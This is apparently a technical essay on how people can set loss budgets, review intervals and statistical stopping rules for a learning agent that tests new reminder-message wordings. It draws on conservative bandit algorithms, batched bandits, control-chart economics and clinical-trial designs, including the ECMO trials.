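**A limit for each episode.** Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, require the expected reward to stay above a threshold in every episode, so the agent can't use surplus reward from one episode to offset a loss in a later one. Their algorithm, StepMix, constructs policies that follow the baseline for different numbers of steps and then switch to the policy that looks best. It picks the earliest switch that still looks safe under a pessimistic estimate, then mixes in some of the riskier policy that switches one step earlier, until the estimate just meets the threshold.

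A second algorithm, EpsMix, randomly picks either the baseline or the new policy at the start of each episode and uses it for the whole episode. Li and colleagues prove that, for both algorithms, the stricter constraint increases regret only by a term that hardly grows with time. In simulated problems with only five situations and five actions, neither algorithm broke the constraint.

If each reminder counts as an episode, the agent under EpsMix sends an untried message with a probability of 2%, because 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49. That makes 20 a day on average. But the guarantee only holds on average over the random draw, so it doesn't protect the person who gets the untried message.

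The service could cap expected losses at 70 replies over any seven consecutive days, so that unused budget expires. After a period without exploration, the agent could then send at most 140 untried messages in one day. Gains must not add to this budget. If they did, six days at a 60% reply rate would add 600 replies, enough to allow a whole day with no replies.

The service could set a daily cap by applying the limit of 10 replies to each day separately, with nothing carried over. This allows 20 untried messages a day, regardless of how previous days went. The agent can also choose the 20 recipients at random from the day's list, whereas Wu and colleagues' constraint requires 49 standard messages before each trial.

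The table compares the options for the reminder service. The figures for expiry and the daily cap come from simple arithmetic, not published results. The last column assumes that there is no saved budget at the start and that the number of trials rises with the lower end of the interval, as in the seven-day example above.

| Limit | Untried messages in one day, after 100 quiet days | Replies lost if all fail | Day on which a 60% message can go to everyone |
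|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative budget | 1,000 | 500 | 7 |
| Limit for each reminder | about 20 | about 10 | about 11 |
| Seven-day expiry | 140 | 70 | 7 |
| Daily cap | 20 | 10 | 11 |

The daily cap delays a good message by four days, so the service misses about 400 extra replies, but it keeps each day's expected loss within the owner's limit. Expiry avoids the delay in this example because nothing has expired by day 7, but it allows a much larger loss on a single day.

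The right choice depends on whether losses on different days can offset each other. If staff phone everyone who hasn't replied, 70 extra calls on one day may be impossible even when 10 a day are easy. The reminder owner stated the limit as 10 replies a day, so the daily cap fits best. An owner who cares only about the monthly total could choose expiry. A limit that applies only at certain checkpoints, covered in the next section, gives the agent still more freedom.

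### Who sets α, and from what evidence

The algorithms take α as given. Kazerouni and colleagues write that it depends on how much risk the manager is willing to take. In Wu and colleagues' example, a company chooses 10% because it needs the cash. Neither paper gives a method for choosing α. Later tests used values from 1% to 50%, which suited the experiments but are no guide for a real service.

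The person accountable for the lost replies should set α. For the reminder service, this is the owner. The developers shouldn't set it alone, because a larger α speeds up their experiments while someone else bears the losses. But they can tell the owner what each value would mean in practice.

The owner needs to know how much staff time a lost reply takes. If each one leads to a five-minute phone call, 10 lost replies a day take 50 minutes. At 10%, the calls would take more than four hours. Converting the percentage into staff time lets the owner compare it with the benefit of a better message.

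A smaller α also slows learning. Estimating a reply rate near 50% to within 7 percentage points takes about 200 trials. With no known floor, collecting them takes 10 days at an α of 2%, 20 days at 1%, and 40 days at 0.5%, which is roughly the loss that Meta accepted in its bidding experiment.

The service needs a precise estimate of the baseline's reply rate, because a tolerance of 2% is only one percentage point here. The 5,000 standard messages in the earlier example leave an uncertainty of 1.4 points either way, which is more than the tolerance. The service needs about 9,600 messages, or ten days of records, to reduce the uncertainty to one point, and many more to make it small compared with the tolerance. Wu and colleagues and Kazerouni and colleagues both give versions of their methods that learn the baseline's rate along the way. Their regret is of the same order, but the agent has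 to be more cautious at the start. All of this assumes that the baseline's rate stays constant, which may not hold, as a later section explains.

Finally, someone has to justify any floor above zero. A floor of 30% allows 50 trials a day, but if it is wrong and nobody replies, the service loses 25 replies a day instead of the tolerated 10. Records of earlier wordings give only limited support for a floor. If the service has tried 20 wordings and all had reply rates above 30%, the data are still compatible, at the 95% level, with a 14% chance that a new wording falls below 30%, even if it resembles the old ones. A broken link or a spam filter can also bring the rate to zero, however good the wording is.

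The reminder service should therefore start with an α of 2%, a floor of zero and a cap of 20 short messages a day, with nothing carried over. Reviewers can raise the cap once the data support a higher floor.

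## Choosing the time between reviews

The cap of 20 short messages a day limits the losses the owner expects from exploration, but not the damage from an unnoticed fault. Suppose the short message has done well and everyone now gets it. Then a mail program starts hiding the link in the message, and the reply rate falls to 45%. The service loses 50 replies a day compared with the standard message until someone notices and switches back.

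How many replies it loses in total depends on three lengths of time:

unseen loss = loss per day × (review interval + outcome delay + response time)

The outcome delay matters because a fault that began less than a day before a review doesn't show in that review's figures. The fault then continues until the next review, and after that until people find the cause and change the message.

Suppose the owner will accept at most 300 lost replies from any one fault, which is a month's worth at the tolerated rate of 10 a day. A fault that loses 50 replies a day can then last at most six days. Outcomes arrive a day late and staff need a day to respond, so reviews can be at most four days apart.

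| Fall in the reply rate | Replies lost a day | Longest interval that keeps the loss to 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 20 | 13 days |
| 5 points | 50 | 4 days |
| 10 points | 100 | 1 day |
| 15 points | 150 | 0 days |
| 50 points (no replies at all) | 500 | None: the delay and response alone cost 1,000 |

The owner therefore has to decide what size of fault the reviews should catch. No review schedule can contain the larger faults, so the service needs a faster response to them or an alarm that brings the review forward, which a later section covers.

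The formula also assumes that people recognise a fault at the first review whose figures include any of it. If a 5-point fall began half a day before the last recorded outcome, the figures would show only 25 lost replies, about one and a half times the ordinary daily variation, and reviewers could easily put that down to chance. With a four-day interval, the fault would then last six and a half days and 325 replies would be lost, compared with 275 for a three-day interval. Four days is therefore the upper limit, and a slightly shorter interval is safer.

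### Checking the budget only at reviews

If people look at the results only every four days, the agent could perhaps meet its loss limit only on those days. Garcelon and colleagues studied this in their paper on improved bandit algorithms. They replaced the constraint at every step with one that applies at checkpoints T steps apart:

μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(aₖₜ) ≥ (1 − α) × kT × μ₀, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

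The last subscript on the left stands for k × T, the number of steps up to the k-th checkpoint.

Between checkpoints, the agent may count baseline actions it has not yet taken toward its budget. Before trying an action, it calculates whether the constraint would still hold at the next checkpoint if it used the baseline for every remaining step. Each of those steps would add αμ₀ to the budget, or 0.01 of a reply in the reminder service. The agent still uses pessimistic estimates of everything it has tried, so it explores only as much as the remaining baseline steps can certainly make up for.

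With a checkpoint every four days, the service sends 4,000 reminders between checkpoints. The standard message would bring 2,000 replies and the constraint requires 1,960, so the agent can lose 40. Because the standard message gets a reply half the time, each untried message that gets no reply loses half a reply on average. The agent can therefore send 80 untried messages on the first morning. If none gets a reply, the service loses 40 replies that day, four times the owner's daily limit, but still meets the constraint on the fourth day.

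Garcelon and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their algorithm satisfies the constraint at every checkpoint. Its regret is the ordinary unconstrained method's regret plus an extra term. When checkpoints are close together, the bound on this term is of the same order as when the constraint applies at every step. Once the gap between checkpoints passes a threshold, the bound shrinks as the gap grows and can reach zero.

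That threshold has little practical value for the reminder service. With δ at 5% and the other constants set as favourably as possible, the formula gives a threshold of about 340 million free trials. The agent gets 80 free trials per 4,000 reminders, so the checkpoints would have to be more than 40,000 years apart.

The simulations are more encouraging. Garcelon and colleagues used the same kind of ten-action problems as in their comparison with Conservative UCB, again with α at 5%. They ran 20,000 decisions and tried 15 gaps between checkpoints, from a single step to the whole run. Regret came closer to that of ordinary UCB as the gap grew. A small difference remained even when the only checkpoint was at the end, because the pessimistic estimates still ruled out some actions UCB would have taken.

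They also tested checkpoints on the joke ratings, with 100,000 decisions for each user and a checkpoint every 5,000, 10,000 or 12,000 decisions. At first the agent explored like the unconstrained method and exceeded the budget that would have applied at every step. It then went back to the baseline to recover before the checkpoint. The regret again approached that of the unconstrained method as the gap between checkpoints grew.

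The agent can fall below the required total between reviews only if it knows when the next review will come. Garcelon and colleagues point out that if the review times are completely arbitrary, the agent has to satisfy the constraint at every step to be sure of passing. Suppose an auditor arrives unannounced on the evening of the first day, after 80 failed messages. The expected total is 460 replies and the auditor requires 490, so the agent fails the audit even though it has followed its checkpoint rule exactly. An owner who wants surprise audits of the running loss has to give the agent the stricter every-step rule from the start and accept slower learning.

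As a compromise, the owner can promise that audits will never be less than two days apart. The agent can then plan for gaps of 2,000 reminders and send 40 untried messages at once. If the times are random but follow a known distribution, the agent can plan for a gap that the actual one will very probably exceed. People can audit other things, such as message texts or logs, without warning and without reducing how much the agent may explore.

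The reminder service should keep its daily cap, because 40 extra phone calls on Monday are a problem even if the total is back to normal by Thursday. Since the cap applies every day, auditors can also check the running loss at any time.

### Freezing the policy between reviews

If the agent changes its policy continuously, reviewers may approve one policy on Monday and find on Thursday that the service has been running several others. To prevent this, the service can freeze the policy between reviews. The agent still sends the approved number of short messages and records the results, but it uses them to change its policy only at the next review.

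Researchers use the batched bandit problem to study how much slower an agent learns when it makes its decisions in a few groups and sees each group's results only when that group ends. The motivating example in *Batched bandit problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) is clinical trials, where doctors treat many patients before they know how the first ones did.

The explore-then-commit method compares two actions. It uses both equally often in each batch, then tests whether one is clearly better. If so, it uses only that one from then on. If the test is still undecided before the last batch, the method picks the action with the higher average reward, because no later decision could benefit from more exploration.

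Perchet and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret for n decisions split into M batches grows like n^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))), apart from logarithmic factors. Without batches, it grows like √n. The reminder service makes 365,000 decisions a year, which gives these growth terms:

| Batches | Reviews before the last batch | Growth term | Compared with no batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | about 5,100 | 8.5 times |
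| 3 | 2 | about 1,500 | 2.5 times |
| 4 | 3 | about 930 | 1.5 times |
| 5 | 4 | about 740 | 1.2 times |
| No batches | | about 600 | |

About log₂(log n) batches are enough to reach the √n rate. This number grows slowly, from 3.7 for one year of reminders to 3.9 for ten.

However, the batches must have the right lengths. With four batches, and ignoring constant factors, the formulas of Perchet and colleagues put the three reviews at about 1,500, 17,000 and 56,000 reminders, or around days 2, 17 and 56. Early reviews are close together because a large difference between the messages can be detected quickly and makes each day of delay more harmful. Later reviews can be far apart because any difference not yet detected would be small.

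Batches of equal length do badly when there are few of them. If the service divided the year into five equal batches, half of the first 73,000 reminders would carry the worse message. If the two messages' reply rates differed by 10 percentage points, the service would lose 3,650 replies before the first review. With four-day batches, it would lose 200 because the first batch is shorter.

In *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2019) extended the method to any number of actions. Their version uses all remaining actions equally often in each batch, then drops those whose average reward is too far below the best. It needs log log n batches, up to a constant factor, to achieve the best worst-case rate, and they proved that no method can achieve this rate with substantially fewer. They also found that letting the agent choose the length of each batch from the results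 so far hardly improves the worst case.

Worst-case regret is the regret at whichever difference between the actions makes it largest. When the difference is large, an agent without batches has much lower regret, which grows only like log n. An agent with batches needs more reviews to match that. Gao and colleagues show that the regret with M batches is higher by a factor of about n^(1/M), and *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) confirms that a constant multiple of log n batches is enough to remove the factor. For the reminder service, log n is about 13, and reviews every four days give several times as many batches, 91 a year.

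In simulations, four or five batches did about as well as these bounds suggest. Gao and colleagues ran 50,000 decisions with three actions, one with a mean reward of 0.6 and two with 0.5. Four batches did nearly as well as ordinary UCB, which updated after every decision. Perchet and colleagues compared five batches with UCB2, a method that changes its action only occasionally. The five batches had lower regret than UCB2, which used roughly 50 batches, when rewards were normally distributed with means of 0.5 and 0.6 and there were between 10,000 and 40,000 decisions. UCB2 did better in most of their other tests.

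Using fewer batches can save years when outcomes are slow to appear. Perchet and colleagues give the example of a study that measured sexually transmitted infections six months after treatment. The study would take a year and a half with their three batches, but 28 years with the 56 that UCB2 might need.

Using very few batches does limit performance. *Optimal Batched Linear Bandits* (2024) proves that no algorithm with only one or two batches can reach the lowest possible long-run regret on every problem, because the right length for the first batch depends on a difference between actions that isn't yet known. *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025) finds a similar limit for agents that use information about each person and don't know in advance how hard the problem is. Not knowing the difficulty barely affects their performance with about log log n batches, but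 worsens it a great deal with substantially fewer.

These methods would still break the reminder service's budget, because they send each message to half of the recipients. If the short message got no replies, the service would lose 250 a day. The service therefore needs a separate calculation with the daily cap. Suppose again that the short message has a true reply rate of 60%, its observed rate stays there, and reviewers raise the cap at each review as the lower end of the interval rises. With the same formula and timing as before, this happens:

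| Days | Short messages a day | Lower end of the interval at the next review |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 20 | 28% |
| 5–8 | 45 | 41% |
| 9–12 | 105 | 47% |
| 13–16 | 347 | 52% |
| From 17 | 1,000 | |

With daily updates, everyone would get the better message on day 11 instead of day 17. Freezing the policy therefore gives the service about 500 fewer replies, a one-time loss equal to 1.4% of the roughly 35,600 extra replies that the better message would bring over a year with daily updates. Knowing which policy is running is worth this small loss, at least when there are few messages and their effects are stable.

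### How many policy changes an agent needs

Some researchers count policy changes instead of batches. The two counts can differ because an agent may process new data often but rarely change its policy. For the reminder service, staff need time to check each change, so the number of changes is useful for planning.

*A Nearly Optimal and Low-Switching Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a well-known 2011 rule for linear bandits. The agent keeps a matrix that summarises the features of the actions it has taken, and changes its policy only when the determinant of this matrix has doubled. The determinant measures how much the agent has learned about all the features together. With a single new message and no other features, the determinant is essentially the number of trials, so the agent updates after 20 trials, then 40, 80, 160 and so on. If it sent the new message 365,000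 times in a year, it would change its policy at most about 19 times. Its regret is still close to the best possible.

An agent needs more policy changes when its actions affect later situations. Suppose each recipient gets a course of five reminders, the service distinguishes five situations, and the agent chooses between two messages. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with loglog(T) Switching Cost* (Qiao, Yin and colleagues, 2022) proves that the agent's average regret can approach zero only if the number of policy changes is at least of order HSA, where H is the number of steps in a course, S the number of situations and A the number of actions. Here HSA is 50. The paper's algorithm has regret that grows like the square root of n, the total number of steps, and it changes its policy on the order of HSA log log n times. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 130 changes for a year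 of reminders. Comparable earlier methods needed on the order of H²SA log n changes, or about 3,200.

At one change per review, even 130 changes would take more than a year if reviews were four days apart. More data per review doesn't necessarily help. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, asked how many times someone has to deploy a new policy before the agent finds a nearly optimal one. Each deployment collects a fixed amount of data, which may be large but not astronomical.

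The number of deployments needed depends on whether each one uses a single fixed rule or a random mixture of rules. With H steps and d features, fixed rules require on the order of d × H deployments in the worst case. Mixtures reduce this to roughly H, because one deployment can try different rules on different users. For a course of five reminders with ten features, that is about 50 deployments with fixed rules and about five with mixtures, ignoring constant factors.

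Huang and colleagues explain why the number of deployments needed still depends on the number of steps. In a treatment with several stages, patients may refuse to continue if the first stage doesn't work. The agent then gets too few observations of the second stage to learn what works there. It has to find a good first-stage treatment and deploy it before it can collect useful data on the next stage. Adding a million patients to the first deployment would mostly provide more data on the first stage.

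The reminder service treats each reminder as a separate decision, so none of this slows it down yet. If it starts planning whole courses of reminders, learning will probably take many more reviews. Shortening the interval between reviews could help, but only if each course still ends before the next review. Five weekly reminders span about four weeks, so reviews every four days would cover only part of a course each time.

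### What a review costs

So far, the only reason not to review every day has been that learning doesn't require it. Reviews also take time, and factories have had to take that into account for much longer than software companies. They use control charts, which plot measurements of regular samples against upper and lower limits. When a point falls outside the limits, someone looks for a cause.

In 1956, Acheson J. Duncan showed how to choose the sample size, the limits and the time between samples that approximately maximize average net income. In his model, the factory keeps running while people look for the cause of a problem. Sampling more often costs more but shortens the time the factory spends making faulty goods.

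A simple version gives a formula for the interval. Suppose that

- each review costs a,
- faults begin at random, on average λ per day, and never repair themselves,
- each fault costs c per day until a review finds it, and
- every review finds any fault that is present.

With h days between reviews, the reviews cost a/h per day. A fault begins on average halfway between two reviews, so it runs for h/2 days before people find it. If faults are rare, they therefore cost about λch/2 per day. The total is

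a/h + λch/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −a/h² + λc/2, is zero, which gives

h = √(2a/(λc))

At this interval the two costs are equal. Each day of outcome delay or response time adds λc however often people hold reviews, so neither changes the best interval.

If each lost reply requires the five-minute phone call, a 5-point fall takes 250 minutes of staff time a day. If a review takes two people an hour each, it uses 120 minutes. If such a fault occurs once every 60 days on average, the best interval between reviews is √(2 × 120 × 60/250), or about 7.6 days.

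| Days between reviews | Reviews, minutes a day | Undetected faults, minutes a day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 4 | 64 |
| 4 | 30 | 8 | 38 |
| 7.6 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| 15 | 8 | 31 | 39 |
| 30 | 4 | 63 | 67 |

The total changes little near the minimum. An interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the total by only 25%. This helps because nobody knows the fault rate of a new service well. If faults are four times as frequent as estimated, the best interval is half as long as the one chosen, and the total is 25% above the minimum.

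The square-root rule minimises the average loss over many faults, while the owner's cap of 300 limits the damage from each one. The service should use the shorter of the two intervals they give, which is four days. The average loss is then about seven minutes a day higher than with the interval from the square-root rule.

*An approximate economically optimal inspection interval for production processes* (Deeb and Hryniewicz, 2008) includes reviewers' mistakes in its formula. If a review misses a fault with probability β, the fault may last for several intervals. For a long-running process, this multiplies the best interval by √((1 − β)/(1 + β)), so reviewers who miss half of all faults should meet every 4.4 days instead of every 7.6. False alarms have the opposite effect because they lengthen the average review. If one review in ten leads to ten hours of needless investigation, the average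 review takes an hour longer and the best interval rises to 9.3 days.

Deeb and Hryniewicz compared their formula with exact numerical solutions and found that it always gave a slightly shorter interval. In one case, where the exact interval was about 15% of the average time between faults, the formula's result was 5% too short and the loss was almost the same. The reminder service is close to this case, since its interval of 7.6 days is 13% of the 60-day average time between faults. The formula was less accurate when inspections were expensive compared with the benefit of finding a fault.

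A constant fault rate is a less suitable assumption for a learning agent than for a machine. A policy change can itself cause faults, so faults are probably more frequent just after a change. *Determining the Most Appropriate Sampling Interval for a Shewhart X-Chart* (1986), a thesis that builds on Duncan's model, proposes switching the interval when the rate of disturbances changes. If faults occurred every 15 days in the weeks after the service introduced a new message, the square-root rule would give an interval of 3.8 days instead of 7.6. An owner without a strict cap could hold reviews every four days at first and once a week later.

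### Days, decisions or events

An interval of four days is the same as one of 4,000 reminders while the service sends 1,000 reminders a day, but the two have different effects when the volume changes. The table shows how many replies the service would lose to a 5-point fall before anyone corrected it, again assuming a day's delay and a day's response.

| Reminders a day | Review every 4 days | Review every 4,000 reminders |
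|---|---|---|
| 500 | 150 | 250 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 300 |
| 3,000 | 900 | 500 |

Scheduling reviews by the number of decisions gives better protection when the service grows, but it can't shorten the two days taken up by the delay and the response. At 3,000 reminders a day, those two days alone use up the whole cap. When the service shrinks, counting decisions can postpone a review for too long. At 100 reminders a day, the next review would be 40 days away. The loss in replies would stay small, but a message that upsets people could run for more than a month.

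Reviews can also depend on events, as with the rule that waits for the evidence to double. This saves effort because people meet only when there is enough new evidence to change the policy. But at 20 trials a day, one doubling would come on day 64 and the next on day 128, so a fault could run for two months between reviews. Huang and colleagues also object that preparing and testing a new policy takes time, so an organisation often can't change it as soon as the data would justify it. They consider deployments of similar, fixed size more realistic.

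Regular intervals aren't always the cheapest. *Economic Design of a Partially Dynamic X̄-Control Chart* (1989) notes that earlier research on control charts had shown this, but that factories preferred fixed settings because they were easier to administer. It proposes intervals of random length as a practical alternative. For a learning agent, randomly timed reviews would bring back the problem of unannounced audits if the budget depended on checkpoints. They would also make it harder to guarantee a maximum gap between reviews.

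Reviews are best scheduled by calendar, because people can plan for them and they happen even when the data look normal. A strict four-day cycle would sometimes fall on a weekend, so reviews of the reminder service should be on Mondays and Thursdays. The gaps are then three and four days, and staff are at work the day after each review to make changes. The next review should happen early if the service has sent 4,000 reminders since the last one, or if an event makes the old figures a poor guide, such as a new mail provider or a change in who receives the reminders.

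## Stopping rules for planned reviews

Reviews every Monday and Thursday give people 104 chances a year to judge the short message. If they stop as soon as the figures look bad enough or good enough, random variation will eventually produce figures that lead them to stop. A stopping rule therefore has to account for the number of reviews.

The usual measure of how far a result lies from what chance would produce is the z-score. For a message with reply rate p after n reminders, compared with a known rate of 50%, it is

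z = (p − 0.5) / (0.5/√n)

If the message really has a reply rate of 50%, a single test gives a z beyond 1.96 in either direction 5% of the time. People who test again after more results have arrived get another chance to be wrong. In 1969 Peter Armitage and two colleagues calculated how fast the error grows when the tests are evenly spaced:

| Tests at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false positive |
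|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

Five tests on separate data would give an error rate of 23%. The rate is 14% here because each test reuses the results of the earlier ones, so the z-scores tend to move together. Reviewers who believe they are accepting a 5% error rate are still accepting almost three times that.

### Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming

Statisticians solved this problem for clinical trials, where doctors want to stop early if one treatment is clearly better but can't analyse the data after every patient. A group sequential test fixes the number of tests in advance and raises the boundary z must cross, so that the chance of a false positive over all the tests together is 5%.

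Stuart Pocock proposed in 1977 that the boundary should be the same at every test, which makes it 2.41 for five tests. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979 that it should start very high and fall with each test. For five tests, their boundary at the k-th test is 2.04 × √(5/k), so it falls to 2.04 at the last test, close to the 1.96 used for a single test.

Suppose the owner plans five tests of the short message, one after every 200 results. The table gives the boundaries and the number of replies at which reviewers would conclude that the message is worse.

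| Results so far | Pocock | Stop at | O'Brien–Fleming | Stop at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.41 | 82 replies or fewer | 4.56 | 67 replies or fewer |
| 400 | 2.41 | 175 | 3.23 | 167 |
| 600 | 2.41 | 270 | 2.63 | 267 |
| 800 | 2.41 | 365 | 2.28 | 367 |
| 1,000 | 2.41 | 461 | 2.04 | 467 |

By the second test, the short message has 168 replies from 400 reminders, a rate of 42%. The z-score is (0.42 − 0.5)/0.025 = −3.2, which easily crosses Pocock's boundary but misses O'Brien–Fleming's by a single reply.

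The O'Brien–Fleming column is equivalent to stopping at any test where the message is 33 or more replies short of half. Pocock's boundary allows a shortfall of only 17 replies at the first test but 38 at the last. Pocock's boundary is therefore better for detecting a large difference early, while O'Brien–Fleming is more likely to detect a small one by the last test. If the short message's true rate is 55%, O'Brien–Fleming will detect the improvement within the 1,000 reminders about 88% of the time and Pocock about 82%.

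At 20 short messages a day, 200 results take ten days to collect, so about every third review includes a test. At the other reviews, people still look for faults and read complaints, but they don't judge the reply rate.

### When the review date moves

Reviews rarely fall exactly on the 200th result. Reviewers could count only the first 200 and leave the rest for the next test, but that wastes data and doesn't help if somebody cancels a review. In 1983, Gordon Lan and David DeMets removed the need for a fixed timetable with a method called alpha spending.

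The owner decides beforehand how much of the 5% error may be used up by the time a given share of the planned data has arrived. One common choice, which imitates Pocock's boundary, is

error spent = 5% × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

where t is the share of the data collected so far. With 200 of 1,000 results, t is 0.2 and the first test may spend 1.5%, which corresponds to a boundary of 2.44. If the first test slips until 300 results are in, it may spend 2.1%, and the boundary becomes 2.31. At each later test, software finds the boundary at which the chance of crossing for the first time equals the error newly released. When t reaches 1, the whole 5% is gone.

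A second function approximates the O'Brien–Fleming rule and spends almost no error at the start, about 0.0001% by the first of five equally spaced tests and 0.08% by the second.

The method still works if a test is moved because of a holiday. But if someone moves it because the results look interesting, such as by bringing it forward after a poor week, the timing depends on the data and the error can exceed 5%. Looking at the results at unplanned times requires a different kind of interval, which the next section explains. The owner must also fix the total number of results in advance, because t can't be calculated without it.

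### Harm, benefit and futility

Reviewers can stop a test because the new message is worse, because it is better, or because it is unlikely to prove better even if the test continues. How serious a mistake is depends on the reason for stopping, so the boundaries needn't be the same.

When a test stops for harm, people go back to receiving the standard message, which has a long record. If the decision to stop is wrong, the service loses a message that might have been good. Wrong stops are more common when the boundary is easier to cross, but most of them involve messages that are no better than the standard one, so stopping those tests loses nothing. The table compares three harm boundaries over the same five tests.

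| Harm boundary | A 40% message stops at the first test | A 50% message is ever stopped as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| −1.96 at every test | 83% | 7% |
| Pocock | 64% | 2.5% |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 4% | 2.5% |

A message with a true rate of 55% would almost never cross any of these harm boundaries. Even at −1.96, it has less than one chance in a thousand of being dropped at the first test, which is the one most likely to drop it. This is a strong reason to use a loose harm boundary. The choice of boundary has only a modest effect on the number of replies, because the cap of 20 messages a day means that a message with a true rate of 40% loses only 20 replies in the ten days between tests. The boundary matters more where each failure does serious harm, or where the failures that people count are signs of a worse problem.

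A review plan that provides only for success has no rule for unexpected harm. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Doctors already prescribed such drugs widely, reasoning that irregular heartbeats lead to sudden death, and hardly anyone expected harm. In 1989 the investigators stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after 56 of 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo.

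Stopping for benefit calls for more evidence, because once reviewers adopt the short message, 1,000 people a day receive it instead of 20. Early results that cross a boundary also tend to overstate the benefit. To cross Pocock's boundary at the first test, a message needs 118 replies from 200, or 59%, so if its true rate is 55%, the estimate that led to its adoption is at least four points too high. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary requires 133 replies at the first test and 333 from 600, or 55.5%, at the third. A very good message can still cross both boundaries by the second test, where 240 replies from 400 give a z of 4.

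Stopping a test for futility frees the 20 places a day for other uses. Suppose a reply rate of 55% is the smallest improvement worth having, and the short message has 300 replies after 600 reminders. It would need 233 more from the last 400 to cross the O'Brien–Fleming boundary at the end, and the chance of that is about 10% even if its true rate is 55%. At the third test, reviewers could drop any message whose chance, calculated this way, is below 20%, which means any message with about 304 replies or fewer. This rule drops nearly two thirds of the messages that are no better than the standard one and saves 20 days on each. It also drops about 2% of the messages with a true rate of 55%.

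Trial statisticians usually make the futility rule non-binding by calculating the benefit boundary as if the futility rule did not exist. Reviewers can then overrule the futility rule without raising the chance of a false success. They might do so, for example, because a message costs less to send.

For the reminder service, Pocock's boundary is suitable for judging harm and O'Brien–Fleming's for judging benefit. With 168 replies from 400, reviewers would drop the short message. It has lost about 32 replies over 20 days, and the owner would have tolerated losing 200. An owner with many other texts to try could reasonably use −1.96 as the boundary for harm, because dropping a good text by mistake would matter less.

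### Trials that shift patients towards the better treatment

So far the number of short messages has stayed the same between tests, but a learning agent changes it. Some clinical trials do this too, using response-adaptive randomisation. As results come in, the trial gives new patients a higher chance of getting the treatment that is doing better. Thompson sampling, described in the first section, is one of these methods, and William Thompson proposed it in 1933 with medical treatments in mind.

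The argument for such trials is that they spare some patients the worse treatment. Suppose a trial with equal groups needs 200 patients in each. If nine in ten patients get the better treatment instead, only about 111 need to get the worse one for the same precision. Patients may also be more willing to join, and when there are many treatments, the trial can quickly assign fewer patients to the poor ones.

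But the trial then needs 1,111 patients instead of 400, so it takes longer, and everyone outside it waits longer for the answer. Chance early results can also lead the trial to give most patients the worse treatment for a while. Edward Korn and Boris Freidlin compared the designs in 2011 and found that for two treatments, adaptive randomisation had little or no advantage over a fixed ratio. Supporters such as Donald Berry replied that the method does better with several treatments, which is where they mainly wanted to use it.

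The first objection hardly applies to a reminder service, though the objection about early luck applies in full. Trials are short of patients, while the service sends 980 standard messages a day anyway, so an unequal split barely reduces its precision. After 20 days, comparing the 400 short messages with the 19,600 standard ones sent over the same period, instead of with a known rate of 50%, would change z only from −3.2 to −3.17.

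### The ECMO trials

The most disputed use of response-adaptive randomisation involved newborns with failing lungs. Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, or ECMO, takes blood out of the body, adds oxygen and returns it, which gives the lungs time to recover. In the early 1980s, Robert Bartlett and his colleagues at the University of Michigan had good results with ECMO and expected most babies on conventional treatment to die. They wanted a randomised trial that gave as few babies as possible the treatment they believed was worse.

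The doctors used a "randomised play-the-winner" rule, which works like drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with one ball for each of the two treatments. For each baby, the doctors draw a ball, give that treatment and put the ball back. They then add a ball for the same treatment if the baby survives, or for the other treatment if the baby dies.

The first baby got ECMO and survived, so there were then two ECMO balls and one conventional ball. The second baby had a one-in-three chance of conventional treatment, received it, and died. That raised the chance of ECMO to three in four for the third baby, and the chance rose further with each baby who survived on ECMO. When the trial ended, 11 babies had received ECMO and all had survived, and only the second baby had received conventional treatment.

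The design worked as intended but convinced few skeptics. The trial's only evidence on conventional treatment came from one baby, who was already very ill. If one of the 12 babies was going to die regardless of treatment, there was a one in 12 (8%) chance that it would be the one treated conventionally. Statisticians published analyses that accounted for the urn in different ways, and they disagreed about how strong the evidence was.

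Doctors in Boston ran a second trial to get firmer evidence while still limiting deaths. They randomised babies in equal proportions until four had died on one treatment, then gave everyone the other. The UK trial that followed used equal allocation throughout.

| Trial | Allocation | Survived on ECMO | Survived on conventional treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, published 1985 | Urn | 11 of 11 | 0 of 1 |
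| Boston, published 1989 | Equal, then all ECMO | 28 of 29 | 6 of 10 |
| UK, published 1996 | Equal | 63 of 93 | 38 of 92 |

In the randomised stage of the Boston trial, nine of nine babies survived on ECMO and six of ten on conventional treatment, a difference that chance would produce about 5% of the time. Some statisticians thought this was too little evidence to settle the matter. Others, including Richard Royall, argued that the doctors should not have randomised any baby to conventional treatment, because they already had enough reason to believe in ECMO. The doctors asked for consent only from the parents of babies assigned to ECMO, so the other parents did not know that their child was in a trial.

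The UK trial stopped early on the advice of its data monitoring committee, and its result largely ended the argument about survival. It is hard to say how many lives the Michigan design saved. Only one baby in the Michigan trial received conventional treatment, but 102 babies received it in the two later trials. If the 92 in the UK trial had died at the same rate as those assigned to ECMO, about 24 more would have lived. Some doctors would probably have asked for another trial whatever the Michigan result, but a first trial with 20 or 30 babies in each group would have been much harder to dismiss.

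### What a learning agent can borrow

Later adaptive trials adopted several safeguards, and most of them carry over to an agent.

Many adaptive trials begin with a period of equal allocation, so that a few early results can't change the odds of receiving each treatment. In the Michigan ECMO trial, two outcomes were enough to move those odds to three to one. Suppose a reminder service can't send a new short message as often as its standard one without exceeding its budget. Its agent can still send the new message a fixed 20 times a day until the first review, whatever the early replies. If the service is testing several new messages, the agent can divide the 20 equally among them.

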